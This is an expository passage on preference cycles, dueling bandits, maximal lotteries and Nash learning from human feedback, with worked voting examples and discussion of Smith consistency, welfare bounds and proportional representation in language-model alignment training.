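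Another source of human data is the Moral Machine experiment, in which people chose whom a runaway car should hit. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that three underlying orderings, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, describe those choices. A mix of orderings makes cycles possible, but if 59% of people shared exactly the same ranking, that ranking would win every majority vote and there would be no cycles. The fitted orderings are noisy, so we can't infer the actual cycle rate from them.

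*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested AI judges on long answers to questions and found that GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. These are contradictions within one judge's choices, not disagreements between people.

Chawla and colleagues asked seven language models to compare the same items repeatedly, and found inconsistencies that random noise around a single ordering could not explain. Their test is stricter than a search for cycles. If a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, it must prefer A to C at least 70% of the time to pass. A rate of 55% would fail the test without creating a cycle. Several models even gave conflicting orderings of American cities by population, so inconsistency in an AI judge can come from confusion about facts. This inconsistency matters for training when AI judges supply the labels, but it can't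 be used to estimate how often human preferences form cycles.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treated benchmark metrics such as accuracy, speed and answer length as voters ranking 23 language models. They found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Each subject had many chances to count, because 23 models contain 1,771 groups of three and a cycle under any of the three-metric combinations searched was enough. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, however, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects, which rules out majority cycles. The study shows that conflicting criteria can easily produce cycles, but it didn't measure how often annotators' majorities do.

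### Learning the winners from noisy comparisons

A real cycle cannot be distinguished from noise with only one label per pair. Suppose three responses form a cycle in the population, each beating the next by two to one. If a different random person labels each pair, the three labels form a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³, or 33%. If everyone is indifferent and answers at random, the probability is 25%. In the population where Z beats both X and Y, it is 24%. These probabilities are close, so seeing a cycle in the labels barely helps to distinguish the three cases.

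Repeated labels can settle the question, but close contests need many of them. By a standard statistical bound, it takes about 185 independent labels to distinguish a 60–40 preference from an even split with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 for a 51–49 preference.

Research on *dueling bandits* studies how to choose such comparisons well. In each round, an algorithm chooses two options and observes one noisy preference between them. Ramamohan, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2016), in *Dueling Bandits*, designed a family of algorithms to find the Smith set, the uncovered set, the Banks set or the Copeland winners. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) explain in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that each algorithm keeps an upper estimate of each option's chance of beating each other option. It uses these estimates to pick a potential winner, then compares it with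 the option most likely to show that it doesn't belong in the winning set.

The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the total loss from choosing options outside the winning set. For K options and T rounds, the regret of these algorithms grows at most in proportion to K² log T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. The K² reflects the number of pairs, since without assumptions about the preferences, the result for one pair is little help in predicting another. This bound omits a factor that depends on the margins, because near-ties take longer to resolve.

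Dey (2018), in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, proves that finding the Copeland winners can require comparing every pair of responses, even without noise, when each comparison reveals the true majority. For 100 responses, that is 4,950 comparisons, while 192 are enough to find a Condorcet winner or establish that there is none. Finding the Smith set or the uncovered set among n responses also takes a number of comparisons proportional to n² in the worst case, but far fewer if the Smith set is small.

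In RLHF, each prompt has its own set of responses and therefore its own tournament. At 185 labels per pair, a prompt with four responses needs 1,110 labels, so all the comparisons in Community Alignment would cover only about 210 prompts. A dueling bandit algorithm could save labels by stopping early on lopsided pairs, but it needs each answer before it can choose the next comparison, which is difficult when labels arrive in batches.

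## The von Neumann winner and Nash learning from human feedback

The *von Neumann winner* is a lottery over responses that no other response or lottery beats on average. It is the best strategy in a game where two players each name a response, and the first player's payoff is the margin by which the first response beats the second. A win by 15 votes to 8 is worth seven points, and a win by 12 to 11 is worth one. The bipartisan set comes from the same game with every win worth one point.

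Both players have the same options, and whatever one gains the other loses, so neither can guarantee more than zero on average. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a player can guarantee an average of at least zero by choosing among the options at random with the right probabilities. A linear program finds this lottery from the margins, and Halpern and colleagues note that it is unique except in special cases involving ties.

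The lottery has several names because researchers discovered it more than once. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965, and Fishburn developed the theory in 1984 under the name *maximal lotteries*. Miroslav Dudík and co-authors arrived at it in 2015 while studying dueling bandits, and called it the von Neumann winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend it for alignment partly because Brandl and Brandt proved in 2020 that no other randomised rule satisfies a probabilistic version of Arrow's conditions.

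### The lottery for the 23 voters

In the cycle among 23 voters, A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C gets 1/11. The table shows the margin a player earns by naming each option against this lottery.

| Option named | Against A (3/11) | Against B (7/11) | Against C (1/11) | Average |
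|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | −7 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| C | +7 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Every option breaks even, so no mixture of them can do better. B gets the most probability because its only defeat is by a single vote. C, which has the highest Borda score, gets the least.

Under this formula, an option can gain support and lose probability. Suppose one of the four voters who rank A, C, B moves C up to first place. C's margin over A grows from seven votes to nine and nothing else changes, but the lottery becomes A 3/13, B 9/13 and C 1/13. C loses probability because its bigger win over A mostly helps B, the option that A beats. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, note that maximal lotteries fail this test of monotonicity, while the Borda rule passes it.

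If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. Otherwise, when no pair is tied, the lottery includes at least three responses. It can't consist of only two, because whichever of them beats the other would also beat the lottery. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't distort the lottery, as it can the Borda and Copeland rules. For example, four copies of B would share B's 7/11. But Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change the lottery, however similar they are.

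### Why the lottery stays inside the Smith set

Suppose a lottery gives some probability to responses outside the Smith set. If it gives them all its probability, any member of the Smith set beats it. If not, take a second lottery that keeps only the members of the Smith set, in the same proportions.

The second lottery has a positive average margin against the first. When the first lottery produces a member of the Smith set, both lotteries are drawing from the same distribution, so the average margin is zero. When the first lottery produces an outsider, the second wins, because every member of the Smith set beats every outsider. The first lottery was therefore not a von Neumann winner.

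Liu and colleagues prove this result for preferences without ties, but the argument also works with ties. A similar argument rules out any response that everyone ranks below some other response. If everyone prefers C to D, then C does at least as well as D against every response, and strictly better against C and D, so moving D's probability to C would give a lottery that beats the original.

### A covered response can still win

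The lottery does not always stay inside the uncovered set. Take five annotators with these rankings, best first:

- Annotator 1: D, A, B, C
- Annotator 2: D, C, A, B
- Annotator 3: A, C, B, D
- Annotators 4 and 5: B, C, D, A

The majority preferences are the same as in the example with three annotators, so C again covers D. Five of the six wins are by 3 to 2, but D beats A by 4 to 1. The von Neumann winner assigns probability 1/5 to A, 3/5 to B and 1/5 to D.

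| Response named | Against A (1/5) | Against B (3/5) | Against D (1/5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | −3 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| C | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1/5 |
| D | +3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

C gets zero probability, even though it beats D and everything that D beats. The bipartisan set ignores the margins, so its lottery still puts one third each on A, B and C. When the margins count, D beats that lottery by a third of a vote on average because of its large win over A.

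Whether this is a defect depends on why someone cares about covering. Two of the five annotators rank D first, so some people do want it. A developer who still wants to exclude covered responses can use majority labels in the game, which gives the bipartisan set's lottery but discards the margins.

### Training a model towards the lottery

Finding the lottery with a linear program requires listing every response, and a language model can produce far too many for that. *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), which Rémi Munos and co-authors at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, instead approximates the lottery through training.

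The developer first trains a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. Because it doesn't score each response separately, it can represent a cycle. One language model's payoff against another is the chance that people prefer its response. This chance equals one half plus half the margin, so the best strategy is the same as in the game with margins.

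Training uses *self-play*. The language model generates several responses to a prompt, the preference model compares them, and the training step raises the probability of responses that do well against the language model's own output. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on a version in which each round multiplies a response's probability by e^(ηw), where w is the response's average win rate against the current model and η sets the step size.

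When preferences form a cycle, the model may keep shifting between responses instead of settling. When it produces A often, C does well. When C becomes common, B does well, and then A again. Huang and colleagues therefore prove convergence for the average of the models from all rounds. The average's distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Developers normally release the last model, which this proof doesn't cover, although some later algorithms have guarantees for the last model.

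Like RLHF, NLHF penalizes moving away from the original model. With a penalty of strength τ, the equilibrium probability of each response is proportional to its original probability times e^(w/τ), where w is the probability that the response beats one drawn from the equilibrium policy. This factor is never zero, so responses outside the Smith set keep some probability, as they do in RLHF. NLHF is therefore Smith-consistent only in the limit as τ goes to zero.

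The size of the effect depends on τ and the original model. Suppose the original model is equally likely to produce two responses, X and Y, and 60% of people prefer X to Y. With τ = 0.1, Y still has a 27% probability, although X is the only member of the Smith set. With τ = 0.01, Y has a probability of about 0.005%. But if the original model was a thousand times more likely to produce Y than X, then X has a probability of only 0.3% at τ = 0.1.

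### Preference models that depend on the order

The proof of Smith consistency assumes that a lottery has an expected win rate of 50% against itself. A learned preference model may violate this assumption. For example, it may predict that 60% of people prefer X to Y when X is listed first, but that only 20% prefer Y to X when Y is listed first, so the two estimates sum to 80% instead of 100%.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study what happens when the payoff is some function Ψ of the true vote share t. They assume that there are no ties and that Ψ is continuous at 1/2. The game is then Smith-consistent if and only if two conditions hold:

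- Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t between 0 and 1
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2

The second condition means that losing a majority vote must give a lower payoff than a tie. The first means that the winner's gain relative to a tie must equal the loser's loss. So if a preference model gives 1/2 when it compares a response with itself, its outputs for the two orderings of any pair must add up to one. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use, including the one in the original NLHF work, do not guarantee this.

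This can go badly wrong. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle, and D loses to all three. When the preference model compares two options in the cycle, it gives the first one listed a 60% chance of winning if it is the majority winner and 20% if it is the loser. When the model compares D with any of the others, it gives the first option 45% if that option is D and 55% otherwise. The model therefore picks the correct majority winner in every comparison, whichever option comes first.

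Now suppose the trained model's response always comes first. If the opponent picks A, B and C equally often, any of those three scores an average of (50 + 60 + 20)/3, or 43%. D scores 45%, and never less against any response. The best strategy is therefore to produce D every time, even though D loses to everything else.

A simple remedy is to ask about both orders and average the first answer with one minus the second. The averaged results for the two orders then add up to one, but this requires a second call to the preference model. Some preference models have this symmetry built in. Shi and colleagues show that finding a Condorcet winner only requires the payoff for a win to be at least as high as for a tie, and the payoff for a loss to be lower than for a tie, which is a less demanding condition.

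### What the training experiments tested

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran the most direct test. They asked Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour out of red, green and blue. For each experiment, they generated 2,048 comparisons, each time drawing two colours and a simulated person and recording which colour that person preferred. They trained one copy of the model with standard RLHF and another with a self-play method from the NLHF family.

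When the simulated population had cyclic preferences, self-play produced each colour about 33% of the time, while the RLHF model always answered green. All three colours have the same Borda score in this population, so the RLHF model's bias towards green was due to chance in the data and training.

This experiment includes a majority cycle and compares the model's output with the predicted lottery. But the population was artificial, and its three margins were equal, so the predicted lottery was uniform. Any method that spreads probability evenly would match it. A population with unequal margins, such as 1, 3 and 7, would be a harder test.

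Huang and colleagues developed a preference model that adds the difference between two ordinary reward scores to a second term that can represent cycles. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of both terms, so the probabilities that each response is preferred to the other always add up to one. To test the model, they took prompts with four rated responses from the UltraFeedback dataset and constructed preferences in which three responses formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. The new model learned this pattern faster and more accurately than an earlier one that had only the cyclic term.

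Those cycles were built from the ratings, and the test involved only the preference model, not a language model trained on it. On RewardBench 2, a general test of preference models, the new model averaged 57.6% with Gemma 2B as its base, compared with 56.4% for the best earlier model. Huang and colleagues then trained language models by self-play and measured their win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The full method scored 46.8%, while self-play scored 40.9% with a Bradley–Terry preference model and 42.1% with the purely cyclic one.

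These win rates don't show whether the trained model handles cycles correctly. The improvement could come from better ranking of ordinary good and bad responses, or from the training schedule, which the full method also changed. The cyclic term's share of the scores doesn't measure real cycles either, because Huang and colleagues found that this term may also capture some ordinary ranking information.

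*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a different game, in which a Leader answers first and a Follower sees the answer and tries to improve on it. With no penalty, the Leader picks the response whose worst defeat is smallest. For the 23 voters this is B, which loses only to A, by one vote. A fixed answer may suit applications that need consistency, but this rule can pick a response outside the Smith set. If A, B and C beat one another in a cycle by large margins and D loses to each of them by a single vote, the Leader picks D.

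The paper's main comparison used HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 dialogues with human ratings, and a model with half a billion parameters. NLHF's responses beat those of RLHF 60.7% of the time. The Leader roughly tied with NLHF, at 50.3%, and the Follower beat NLHF 59.4% of the time. These win rates were computed with a preference model estimated from the dataset, so they measure how well each method did under that model, not whether the response probabilities matched a von Neumann winner on prompts where preferences cycle.

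### Welfare and proportional representation

One argument for NLHF concerns *welfare*, the average benefit that people get from a response. Comparisons don't measure how strongly someone prefers one response to another. Suppose 51% of people value response X at 0.1 and response Y at 0, and the other 49% value Y at 1 and X at 0. X wins the vote, but Y has almost ten times the welfare.

Halpern and colleagues report results by Gölz and co-authors on how large such losses can get. They assume that every person's values lie between 0 and 1, that each person makes one comparison, and that choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, in which a parameter η controls how reliably people choose the response they value more. When η is large, every rule that uses only these comparisons can produce welfare lower than the best possible by a factor of about η/2. The von Neumann winner achieves this bound. For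 reward training without a penalty, the worst-case factor is at least about η and at most on the order of η².

NLHF keeps its guarantee under a penalty for moving away from the original model, provided it is compared with the best policy that moves no further. This is a good reason to prefer NLHF if the aim is to limit the worst case. The guarantee is weaker evidence about typical cases, and a factor of η/2 can still be a large loss.

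Kim and colleagues object that NLHF neglects minorities. If slightly more than half of people prefer X to Y, NLHF without a penalty always produces X. If a few people change their minds and the majority flips, it always produces Y. Kim and colleagues propose that a response's probability should be at least some positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first, and prove that maximal lotteries can't guarantee this for any fraction. No other Smith-consistent method can either, since it must give Y zero probability when a majority prefers X.

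Liu and colleagues see NLHF as a way to preserve minority preferences, because it mixes responses when there is no Condorcet winner. But the mixture doesn't match the sizes of the groups. Suppose 40% of people rank three responses A, B, C, another 40% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, A, B. The von Neumann winner gives A a probability of 60% and B and C 20% each, even though equal numbers of people rank A and B first. Shi and colleagues also prove that changing the payoff function can't fix this in general, because no smooth function of the vote shares guarantees a unique equilibrium that matches a chosen target distribution.

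Picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite response achieves exact proportionality, but Kim and colleagues show that pairwise data aren't enough to compute this rule. Suppose half of the people rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair is tied, as it would be if half ranked them B, A, C and half ranked them C, A, B. Yet B should be given 0% of the time in the first population and 50% of the time in the second.

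Their alternative estimates which group sizes are consistent with the comparisons, then aims for probabilities roughly proportional to those sizes. A setting shifts the result towards the Condorcet winner, so the developer still has to decide how much a majority should count. It would be a mistake to give a wrong answer to a factual question 40% of the probability because 40% of people prefer it. But if the question is one of taste, always giving the majority's favourite means that a 40% minority never gets the answer it prefers.
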